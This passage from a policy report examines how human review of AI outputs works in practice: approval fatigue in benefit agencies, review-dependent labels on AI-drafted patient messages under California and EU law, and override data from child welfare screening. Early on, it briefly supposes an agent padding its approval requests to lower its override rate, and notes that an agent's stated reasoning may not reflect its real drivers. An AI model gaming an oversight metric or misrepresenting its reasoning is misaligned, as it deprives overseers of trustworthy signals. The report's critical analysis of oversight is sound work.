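If the agent requests approval 12 times per claim, a caseworker with 90 claims a day gets 1,080 requests, which leaves 25 seconds for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The caseworker also has to remember what she has already allowed. An agent's reasoning can be too long to read in the time available and may not reflect what drove its actions.

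Asking for approval only at the end can't prevent harm from an earlier step. An email to Lund's employer reveals that he has claimed benefits, and rejecting the refusal later won't undo that. A better design gives the agent standing permission for steps that stay inside the agency and are easy to reverse, such as recalculating his income, but requires approval before anything that contacts an outsider, changes a payment or can't be undone. The request should show the exact action, including an email's recipient and text, because a caseworker who approves a plan to "verify employment" knows little about what the agent will send.

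The log should group requests by task. If the caseworker approves eleven steps and rejects the twelfth, the override rate is 8% per request, yet she may have reversed the whole result. An agent that sends more requests about trivial steps would also lower its per-request override rate without making better decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating staff, and training people to recognise fatigue. Much of their evidence about agents concerns software developers, so the effect on benefit caseworkers is less certain. But an agency could cheaply guard against this loss of skill by having each caseworker decide a few claims a week without AI. Managers would also learn how long an unaided decision takes.

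### The case against relying on reviewers

The design so far depends on a reviewer with time, evidence and authority catching errors. Ben Green doubts that policymakers should assume this will happen. Gaube and colleagues, citing Green, note that oversight may be humanly impossible in some settings. Mitchell and colleagues draw on his work to argue that governance frameworks specify what overseers must do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

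If Green is right, a legal duty of oversight can make matters worse by reassuring people about a system that nobody effectively checks. It can also shift blame for the system's failures onto its operator. The EDPS calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", a phrase it borrows from the researcher Madeleine Elish that refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A caseworker who gets 43 seconds per claim could be recorded as the reviewer of hundreds of wrong refusals that she never had a chance to prevent.

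While the AI Act was still under negotiation, Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The final act requires human oversight of all high-risk systems without this condition, and the oversight is expected to be effective.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, later ran a large experiment on the question. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which began with 528 people in Italy and Germany acting as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a small loan that tripled, and chose how much to return to the lender.

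The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models left out both. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI's recommendations and 477 had the generic AI's. Those with AI knew which kind they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

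The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

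Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't rubber-stamping its grades. In a review log, this would appear as an override rate of about 45%. Yet the generic AI still changed the overall pattern of their choices. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are judging independently or show that they are rejecting the right outputs.

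Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow a machine's advice algorithm aversion. Article 14 warns overseers only about the opposite problem, relying on the machine too much. Training based on that warning could encourage caseworkers to override good recommendations and favour people like themselves instead.

The experiment is good evidence that telling professionals about a bias doesn't make them correct it. It is weaker evidence about a gate like the one for Lund's claim, because participants made quick online choices for a few euros and had only the same information about applicants as the AI, whereas Lund's caseworker can open the bank statement. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest directing overrides towards things that only a person can judge, giving clearer guidance on when to override, and monitoring the results for bias. Participants had asked for such guidance, and for feedback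 on whether their decisions turned out well.

Gaube and colleagues answer the general criticism by treating oversight as one of several layers of safety. Article 14 supports them, since it gives oversight a particular role where risks remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements. They also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which in practice is close to Walter's demand for proof. On either view, an agency should test its caseworkers together with the software before relying on them.

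CHAP describes a sequence of three modes for such a test. In shadow mode, the software records the AI's outputs but doesn't deliver them. In trial mode, a person reviews every output that goes out. In production mode, the agency's policy determines which outputs need review. CHAP's example rule for moving a system to the next mode requires, among other things, a low override rate and human sign-off. The rule is flawed because caseworkers who accept every output would help a bad system qualify for less review. The agency would do better to have senior staff investigate a random sample of the trial claims.

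## AI-drafted messages to patients: labels that depend on review

The status label on Peter Lund's file shows the next official whether anyone has reviewed the AI system's recommendation. Since January 2025, California has required a label on AI-generated messages to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional reads and reviews the message before it goes out. A reviewed message can therefore reach the patient with no sign that AI was involved, and only the clinic's own records can show that the review happened.

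Most of these messages are replies to questions that patients send through an online portal. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how drafting worked at a large Dutch hospital in 2024. The medical records software combined the patient's question with details from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and medication list, and OpenAI's model GPT-4 drafted an answer. The doctor saw the question and the draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank page. The software would not send a draft directly, so the hospital had a review gate. Like the gate in Lund's agency, it could make a doctor open the draft but could not ensure that the doctor read it.

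### How review removes California's disclaimer

California's AB 3030 covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a person (California Legislature, *California AB 3030*, 2024). The disclaimer must appear at the top of an email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone message (Fox Rothschild, *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities*, 2024). Every clinical message needs one, so a clinic can't comply by putting a single notice in a welcome email (Morgan Lewis, *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI*, 2024). Messages about appointments and bills don't need a disclaimer.

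Neither duty applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message. The exemption is sensible in principle, because a doctor who corrects a draft and sends it under her own name takes responsibility for it, much as she would for a letter her secretary typed. It also gives clinics a reason to review messages, since many would probably prefer to send them without a disclaimer.

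AB 3030 doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review, whereas Colorado's act at least describes what a reviewer must consider. A patient who gets a message without a disclaimer can't tell whether a doctor wrote it, a doctor reviewed an AI draft, or the clinic broke the law by skipping the review. Clinics that break the law face fines and action against their licences, and doctors face professional discipline, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. But an investigator would first have to find out whether anyone read the message.

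The clinic may already have some of the evidence. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues took their timings from the audit log that the hospital's records software routinely keeps. When doctors kept a substantial part of a draft, they took a median of 53 seconds from last opening the patient's message to starting the reply, then spent another 74 seconds before sending it. That is enough time to read a draft of about 50 words and compare it with the question. Two seconds would be too short for that, and a clinic whose doctors replied that quickly would have a problem similar to Cigna's.

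The log should also record the reviewer's licence. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Editing with AI* that nurse educators or patient counsellors could check AI answers first and pass risky or ambiguous ones to doctors. That might be a good use of doctors' time, but in California a message checked only by an unlicensed counsellor would still need the disclaimer.

Clinics that buy these tools to save time may also press doctors to review drafts faster. In the Dutch hospital, doctors who kept much of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per reply in total, and those who started from a blank page took 157, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drafts reduced typing but added reading, and reading is the easiest part for a manager to cut if the clinic still wants to save time.

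Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports similarly mixed results from a newer study. Adopting a drafting tool was associated with slower turnaround overall, although replies that used a draft were faster. Clinicians did no less work after hours. Clinicians choose when to use a draft, and may do so mostly for easy questions that would have been quick to answer anyway.

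### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. These were planted cases, meaning test items with a known answer placed among ordinary ones.

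Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed this last error.

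Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. These figures give the following ranges for each faulty draft:

| What the doctor did | Doctors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Corrected the error | 5 to 7 |
| Edited the draft but left the error | 4 to 8 |
| Sent the draft unedited | 7 to 9 |

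The middle row shows that edits can be poor proof of review. A log would show that those doctors had changed the text, but the patient would still have received the wrong advice.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

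The catch rate in practice could be higher or lower than one-third. The study is small, and its four errors can't represent every mistake an AI system might make. Doctors may also take more care with real patients, whom they often know. But four faulty drafts out of 18 is a high rate. If errors are rarer in a real inbox, doctors have less reason to expect one, and Biro and colleagues note that complacency tends to increase as a system becomes more reliable.

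The study also had no group writing replies without AI, so it is unclear how many of these errors the doctors would have made by themselves. Sharma and colleagues compared answers written with and without AI. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question got one answer written from scratch, one edited from an AI draft and one that a doctor revised by giving the AI instructions. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and complete. Harmful ratings were rare, with 14 for answers written from scratch, 7 for edited drafts and 5 for drafts revised by instruction.

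An AI draft with imperfect review may therefore be better for patients than a doctor's unaided reply, at least for routine questions about a common operation. Part of the advantage probably comes from length, since the unaided replies averaged 90 characters and the edited ones 335. The experiment is less informative about rare emergencies like the child's ketoacidosis, where a draft can give a fluent and complete account of the wrong illness.

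*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors failed to catch some AI errors in the papers patients take home from emergency departments, which is consistent with Biro's result.

### Why edits don't measure accuracy

Clinics can easily count how often staff use drafts and how much they change them. The counts from live use vary widely. At a New York health system, 75 staff used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, 30 primary care doctors saw 21,073 drafts over about a year and used 11% of them, and their use declined over time. Doctors in the Dutch hospital started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but they kept at least 10% of the draft's wording in only about a quarter of all replies.

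Clinicians would also heavily edit a colleague's reply, so heavy editing doesn't show that 80% or 90% of the drafts were wrong. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians each answer the same 40 messages, then treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. A colleague's reply would have reduced the editing by only 24%, compared with 26% for the best AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with some guidance on what to include.

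How much a document changes depends heavily on who edits it, because clinicians differ in style and judgment. They disagree, for instance, about whether a list of warning signs protects or burdens the patient. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of AI-drafted appointment notes rather than messages, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another.

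The eye doctors' changes give some idea of how many edits concern errors. Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions, 9 rewordings and 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content:

27 / (63 + 43 + 9 + 27) = 19%

About four in five edits weren't corrections, though some of the additions gave advice the patient needed. One correction was to a draft that told patients to eat nothing for six hours before surgery. That is right for a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually have a local one and need to fast for only two hours. Measured by the number of words changed, replacing "six" with "two" is a much smaller edit than deleting a polite closing sentence.

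The Dutch study scored drafts by how many words they shared with the final reply, so it has the same limitation. In one example, the draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The doctor rewrote nearly everything, adding sympathy and a further explanation, and changed the wait to four weeks. The score can't distinguish the change in medical advice from the friendlier tone. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that their results imply safe use, but they didn't check whether the replies doctors sent were correct.

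Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study in which changes to messages about clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while the frequent changes about scheduling took the most time in total. A clinic that uses a single edit rate for all its messages may mostly be measuring how accurately the AI handles scheduling rather than medicine.

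Unedited drafts can also be wrong. Sharma's doctors edited only 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. Judging by the average times, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone, which is long enough to read it. But a log would record agreement even where one doctor left in advice to wait one week before washing one's hair. He said he would have advised two weeks, but kept the draft because it was "not completely wrong".

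Clinicians seem to reject bad drafts more often than good ones, so their choices carry some information about draft quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. These counts are rough, because when a doctor independently labelled 100 drafts, the checker assigned exactly the same errors in only 50.

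Chen and colleagues also report that subtle omissions, such as failing to send a patient for urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the drafts that clinicians used. This is consistent with clinicians noticing a wrong name more readily than a missing warning. But those drafts contained only 36 errors, and the increase for missed urgent care was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages at most. Biro's ketoacidosis case is better evidence for the same point.

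Edits will probably become rarer as models improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians compared drafts from the widely used Epic records software with drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which was which. They rated the Epic drafts 2.95 out of 5 and the GPT and Gemini drafts 4.27 and 4.39, and expected the GPT and Gemini drafts to need less editing. Both models are already well behind the best ones. A falling edit rate is as ambiguous as a falling override rate, so a clinic would still need someone to check a random sample of sent replies, including unedited ones.

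### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU also lets human review remove a label, but mainly for published text. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, well before most of the act's duties on high-risk systems. Its main requirements for AI-generated content and chatbots are:

| What it covers | Who must act | Duty | Does human review remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an AI system | Provider | Make sure people know it is AI, unless this is obvious | No |
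| AI-generated text, audio, images and video | Provider | Mark the output in a machine-readable form | No |
| Deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | No |
| AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated it | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |

A hospital that uses AI to write vaccination advice for its website must label the page unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. This duty doesn't apply to a private reply to one patient, whether or not a doctor reads it, because the reply isn't published to inform the public. AB 3030 would require a disclaimer on the same reply if nobody had reviewed it.

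The two exceptions also have different requirements. California's requires a licensed professional to have read the message. Article 50 doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications, and "editorial control" could arguably include a process in which an editor doesn't read every text. But Article 50 does require someone to be responsible for the publication, which AB 3030 leaves to the ordinary rules on doctors and clinics.

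Review doesn't remove the provider's machine-readable mark, so software can still detect that AI produced a reviewed article that has no visible label. AI News' *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* reports that the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines exclude standard editing from the marking duty. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

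The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June, which Jones Day expects to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Under the code, providers should use several layers of marking, so that software may still find one if another is lost, and deployers should label deepfakes and certain texts. Silicon Canals points out that following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, and that organisations that don't sign it must show their own measures are adequate.

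A publisher that relies on the review exception should be ready to prove both of its conditions. The simplest way is to store the approved text with the reviewer's name, the date and the name of whoever holds editorial responsibility. A general policy that "editors check all AI content" would be weak evidence, as the benefit agency's handbook was.

### Wording for the labels

A clinic could go further than either law and put a status label on every message, including those that a doctor has reviewed. Three labels would cover most cases:

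| Label the patient sees | When the software may apply it |
|---|---|
| "AI draft, not reviewed by a person" | AI produced the text and the review log holds no valid review of it |
| "AI draft, reviewed by a family doctor on 4 December 2026" | The log holds a family doctor's review of this exact text |
| "Written by a family doctor" | A doctor wrote the text and the software had not shown her an AI draft |

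The software should choose the label based on the log. If staff choose it from a menu, they can claim a review that didn't happen. An unreviewed clinical message in California would also need the contact instructions and a disclaimer that meets the law's requirements.

The "reviewed" label gives the reviewer's role because patients may reasonably trust a pharmacist's review of a dose more than a receptionist's. The log records the reviewer's name and licence. "Reviewed" is a better word than "verified" or "approved as correct" because it describes what the reviewer did without implying that they found every error.

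The label "Written by a family doctor" is hard to apply when the doctor has seen an AI draft. In the Dutch hospital, doctors who started from a blank page had already seen the draft next to the patient's question, so they may have taken the advice from it even though they typed every word themselves. MHA Online's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* quotes research in which doctors' AI-assisted replies resembled the AI drafts in content, which suggests that doctors may adopt the AI's assessment as well as its phrasing. The label should therefore depend on whether the software displayed a draft.

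### Keeping the label attached to the text

Besides the label that people see, a message can carry metadata, which is information for software, stored with the message but outside its text. For a reviewed reply, the metadata could include the status, the reviewer's role, the review time, the model version, the log entry number and a hash of the approved text.

Visible wording and metadata partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Visible wording survives printing and copying, but anyone can type "reviewed by a family doctor" under a message. Software can check metadata against the log, but the metadata usually disappears when someone pastes the text into another program. The visible label could end with a short reference such as "record 48213", so that a nurse holding a printout can look up the log entry. The EU's machine-readable mark is no substitute, because it shows that AI generated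 a text, not whether a person reviewed it.

Suppose a patient asks whether to take her blood pressure tablet on the morning of her cataract operation. The AI draft advises her to skip it. Her doctor changes this to "take your 5 mg tablet as usual" and approves the reply. An assistant then tidies the layout and accidentally types "50 mg". The label still names the doctor's role, although the doctor never approved that dose.

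A hash check like the one on Lund's letter would detect the change before the reply goes out. The system would then reset the label to "not reviewed" and hold the reply until the doctor reviews it again. The log keeps the AI draft, the version she approved and the later edit, so an investigator can see where "50 mg" came from.

Even a small edit to an approved message should need the doctor's approval, because a single wrong word can matter. One of the four errors in Biro's study was a typo in a medication name, and Chen and colleagues found wrong patient names in the greetings of some drafts. Doctors won't want to approve a whole message again because someone fixed a comma, so the system should show them only the words that changed, which takes a few seconds to check.

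An AI translation or summary of an approved reply is a new AI output and needs its own label. If Sole reads Norwegian more easily than English, her translated message could say "AI translation, not reviewed", with the approved English text below it. Without the label, she might assume her doctor had checked the dose in the Norwegian text.

Copying an approved reply to another patient causes a different problem. An assistant might paste Sole's reply into a message to someone who takes a different tablet and should stop it before surgery. The hash of the text would still match, but the advice would be wrong for that patient. The log entry therefore has to connect the approved text to one patient and one question, and the software should block reuse of the review for anyone else.

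Staff may also copy only part of a reply. A doctor who wrote "take your tablet as usual, but call us if you feel faint" hasn't approved the first half alone. Text that arrives from elsewhere without a valid log entry should get the status "unknown" until someone reviews it. The software shouldn't treat it as a doctor's own writing, because drafting tools read the patient's chart, and an old AI error pasted there could reappear in the next draft as an established fact.

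### What patients make of a label

There is little direct evidence on how labels affect patients. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients trusted AI answers less when no doctor had validated them. MHA Online describes a March 2025 study in which patients tended to prefer AI-drafted replies but were somewhat less satisfied when told that AI had written them. These results suggest that an AI label makes patients a little more wary, and that adding a doctor's review reassures them.

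That reassurance can be a problem if the review is poor. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI replies, 60 of which contain a harmful error. If nobody reviews them and the label says so, patients might question half of the errors and act on the other half:

60 × 50% = 30 patients harmed

Now suppose doctors review every reply and catch one-third of the errors, as in Biro's study, which leaves 40. The "reviewed" label makes patients less suspicious, so they question only a quarter of them:

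40 × 75% = 30 patients harmed

Under these invented assumptions, patients' extra trust cancels the benefit of the review. The result depends on how much the label changes their behaviour, which no one seems to have measured in practice. If patients rarely question medical advice, whatever its label, the review still prevents about a third of the harm.

The objection is strong against a "reviewed" label based on a single click, but weaker as an argument for omitting the label, which AB 3030 permits. A patient who receives an unlabelled reply signed with her doctor's name will probably assume the doctor wrote it, and may trust it even more than one labelled "reviewed".

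A clinic can reduce the risk without waiting for better studies. It could label a reply "reviewed" only if the log shows that the doctor opened the patient's question and spent a plausible time on the draft. It could also test its reviewers with drafts that contain known errors, and stop using the label if they catch too few. It should keep the contact instructions on reviewed messages, although California exempts those messages from both the instructions and the disclaimer. If a doctor approves a draft that mistakes a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, the parent still needs a phone number to call.

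## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County: recorded overrides and missing outcomes

The doctors in Biro's study missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Call screeners at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have coped better when a software fault gave them wrong risk scores. They also knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history themselves. It is harder to tell whether their decisions were right, because the county learns little about children it doesn't investigate.

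### The tool and its defaults

Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, and the tool is for reports that the county can choose whether to investigate. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool uses administrative records, such as earlier reports about the family, to estimate how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. It then converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

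The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the child again. The county dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a neighbour who keeps phoning makes another report likely regardless of what is happening in the home.

Under the rules the county described in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 triggers a "high-risk protocol". The screener sees that label instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is no investigation. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they do so regularly. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

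The original software labeled the highest-scoring reports "mandatory screen-ins", but a screener could decide against investigating one if a supervisor approved. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an agreement rate of 61% for these reports between December 2016 and November 2018, so staff overrode nearly two in five.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the supervisor's approval but mentions no recorded reason. A reason would make the overrides much more informative. One supervisor might reject a score because it leaves out part of the family's history, while another might accept that the family is high-risk but find that the caller hasn't alleged anything that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Only the first override is evidence of an error in the tool, but without reasons the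 log doesn't distinguish the two.

The tool is still in use. In October 2026, the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it. The studies of Allegheny's screeners below mostly concern the first version, which the county replaced in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019).

### When the software displayed wrong scores

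After the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for parts of families' histories. Screeners had therefore seen some wrong scores, although most were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study how screeners respond to wrong scores, because deliberately giving them false scores would be unethical.

For each report, the researchers compared the score that the screener saw, which the county had stored, with the score that the model produced from corrected data. This comparison would have been impossible without the stored scores, because nobody could recreate the fault afterwards. The analysis covered 11,802 reports on which screeners had a real choice.

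| What the screener saw | What the correct score was | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | Any score | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |

The first two rows differ because screeners didn't just follow the score on the screen. They investigated about twice as many of the reports whose risk the tool had underestimated. Investigators then offered services to more than half of those families, compared with 15% of the other families they visited with scores in that range. This is useful evidence because the investigators didn't know the scores.

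Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the software had wrongly labelled mandatory, and they showed little sign of noticing overestimates below the top scores. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides.

It is also unclear how often screeners noticed an error, because a screener who ignored the score and judged the call herself would produce the same pattern. Screeners didn't ignore the tool entirely. The investigation rate for reports that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. But they may have paid little attention to middling scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range,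 noticed very high or low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match a score.

The screeners could draw on the call and the original records, including history that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. An agency could find out by comparing reviewers hired before and after the tool was introduced, if its log records how long each reviewer has been in the job.

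### Racial gaps with and without discretion

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined whether screeners' discretion widened or narrowed racial gaps. The county then told them of problems in the data and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the results from the corrected data. The last row below is calculated from that paper's counts.

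| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high-risk scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

At either threshold, the tool alone would have produced a larger gap than the screeners did. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's disparities. That is true compared with an automated system, but the county never ran one. The screeners' gap was already 7.8 points and barely changed, so it may be more accurate to say that they didn't adopt the tool's larger gap.

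The corrected data also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using the tool were right for 46.5%. After the correction, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can establish which was more accurate. Because the result reversed when the data were corrected, it is a poor basis for deciding how much discretion to allow workers.

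The county's 2024 paper reports more favourable results. The tool cut the racial gap in investigations by 32% in one evaluation and 46% in another, and the gap among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. The 46% estimate is based on a comparison with reports the tool didn't affect, and the data extend to a later version of the tool. This could explain why the reductions are larger than those in the table above. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a tool that would do worse than people on its own can still help them reduce a gap.

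### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers could consult the score only for randomly chosen households. For those households, the teams recorded consulting the tool in at least 73% of decisions.

Grimon and Mills measured the effects using statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer injury admissions, a drop of about 0.03 per child from an average of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). These results are fairly good evidence of some benefit, but its size is uncertain.

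The teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes suggest that because the score summarized a family's history, they were freer to consider what had changed at home. An agency that judged this tool by how often workers agreed with it would have missed the benefit.

The score also appears to have reduced investigations of low-risk Black children in the trial, but only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. That estimate relies on modelling, because the county couldn't legally or practically let the software decide.

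### Outcomes that nobody sees

Hospital records are valuable here because they cover children whom the county never visited. Allegheny's tool, however, predicts whether a court will remove a child from home. Courts seldom remove a child whose family nobody has investigated, so when a screener decides against a visit, the county usually can't find out whether the tool was right.

This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes become known. In machine learning, a "label" is the known answer for a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in foster care placements.

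Suppose a county receives 2,000 reports and scores half of them as high-risk. The numbers are invented.

| Tool's score | Screener's decision | Reports | Children found in serious danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Investigate | 700 | 275 |
| High | Override, no visit | 300 | Unknown |
| Low | Override, investigate | 200 | 30 |
| Low | No visit | 800 | Unknown |

The files on the 300 overrides of high scores would look the same whether all the children were safe or 200 of them were in danger and nobody phoned again. An analyst who treats "no removal on file" as "no danger" will conclude in both cases that all 300 overrides were correct.

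The analyst could instead look only at the 700 investigated reports, where the tool was right 39% of the time (275 / 700), and assume the same rate for the other 300. That would be correct if screeners overrode scores at random, but they override the ones they find unconvincing. Without any assumption about the missing outcomes, between 275 and 575 of the 1,000 high-risk scores could be right, so the tool's precision could be between 27.5% and 57.5%.

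Matching each overridden report with a similar investigated one doesn't solve the problem if the screener knew something that isn't in the log, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses. For example, two families may have the same score and history on file, but the caller reporting the first sounds frightened, while the caller reporting the second is in a custody dispute with the parent. If the screener investigates only the first family, the result is a poor guide to the second.

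An investigation can also change the outcome. If the investigator finds a real danger and arranges help that makes the home safe, no judge orders a removal, and two years later the high score looks like a false alarm.

### Comparing lenient and strict screeners

Differences between screeners can supply some of the missing information. Suppose the phone system randomly assigned each of the 1,000 high-risk reports to one of two screeners.

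| | Strict screener | Lenient screener |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk reports received | 500 | 500 |
| Investigated | 450 | 250 |
| Children found in serious danger | 150 | 125 |
| Share of investigations that found danger | 33% | 50% |
| Not investigated | 50 | 250 |

The two screeners' groups of reports should contain about the same number of endangered children. The strict screener's group has at least 150, so the lenient screener probably missed at least 25, even though her judgment appears better because half of her investigations found a child in danger.

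The strict screener's group can't contain more than 200 endangered children, because she left only 50 reports uninvestigated. If each group has 150 to 200, there are 300 to 400 in all, and the tool's precision is between 30% and 40%, a much narrower range than the earlier one. It also means that 25 to 75 of the lenient screener's 250 overrides, or 10% to 30%, were wrong.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

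- Assignment really is random. If the lenient screener works weekday mornings and gets more calls from schools, the groups may differ in risk.
- Screeners affect what investigators find only by deciding which reports to send. If the strict screener also writes better notes, her investigators may find dangers that others would miss.
- There are enough reports to rule out chance. With 500 each, luck could easily account for much of the 25-child difference.

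*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of this method to 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners in Michigan. The state's phone system gives each call to the available screener who has waited longest, so assignment is close to random within a shift. The outcome was whether the county would investigate a child again within six months if the child stayed at home. This outcome is missing for children in foster care, since nobody can observe how they would have fared at home.

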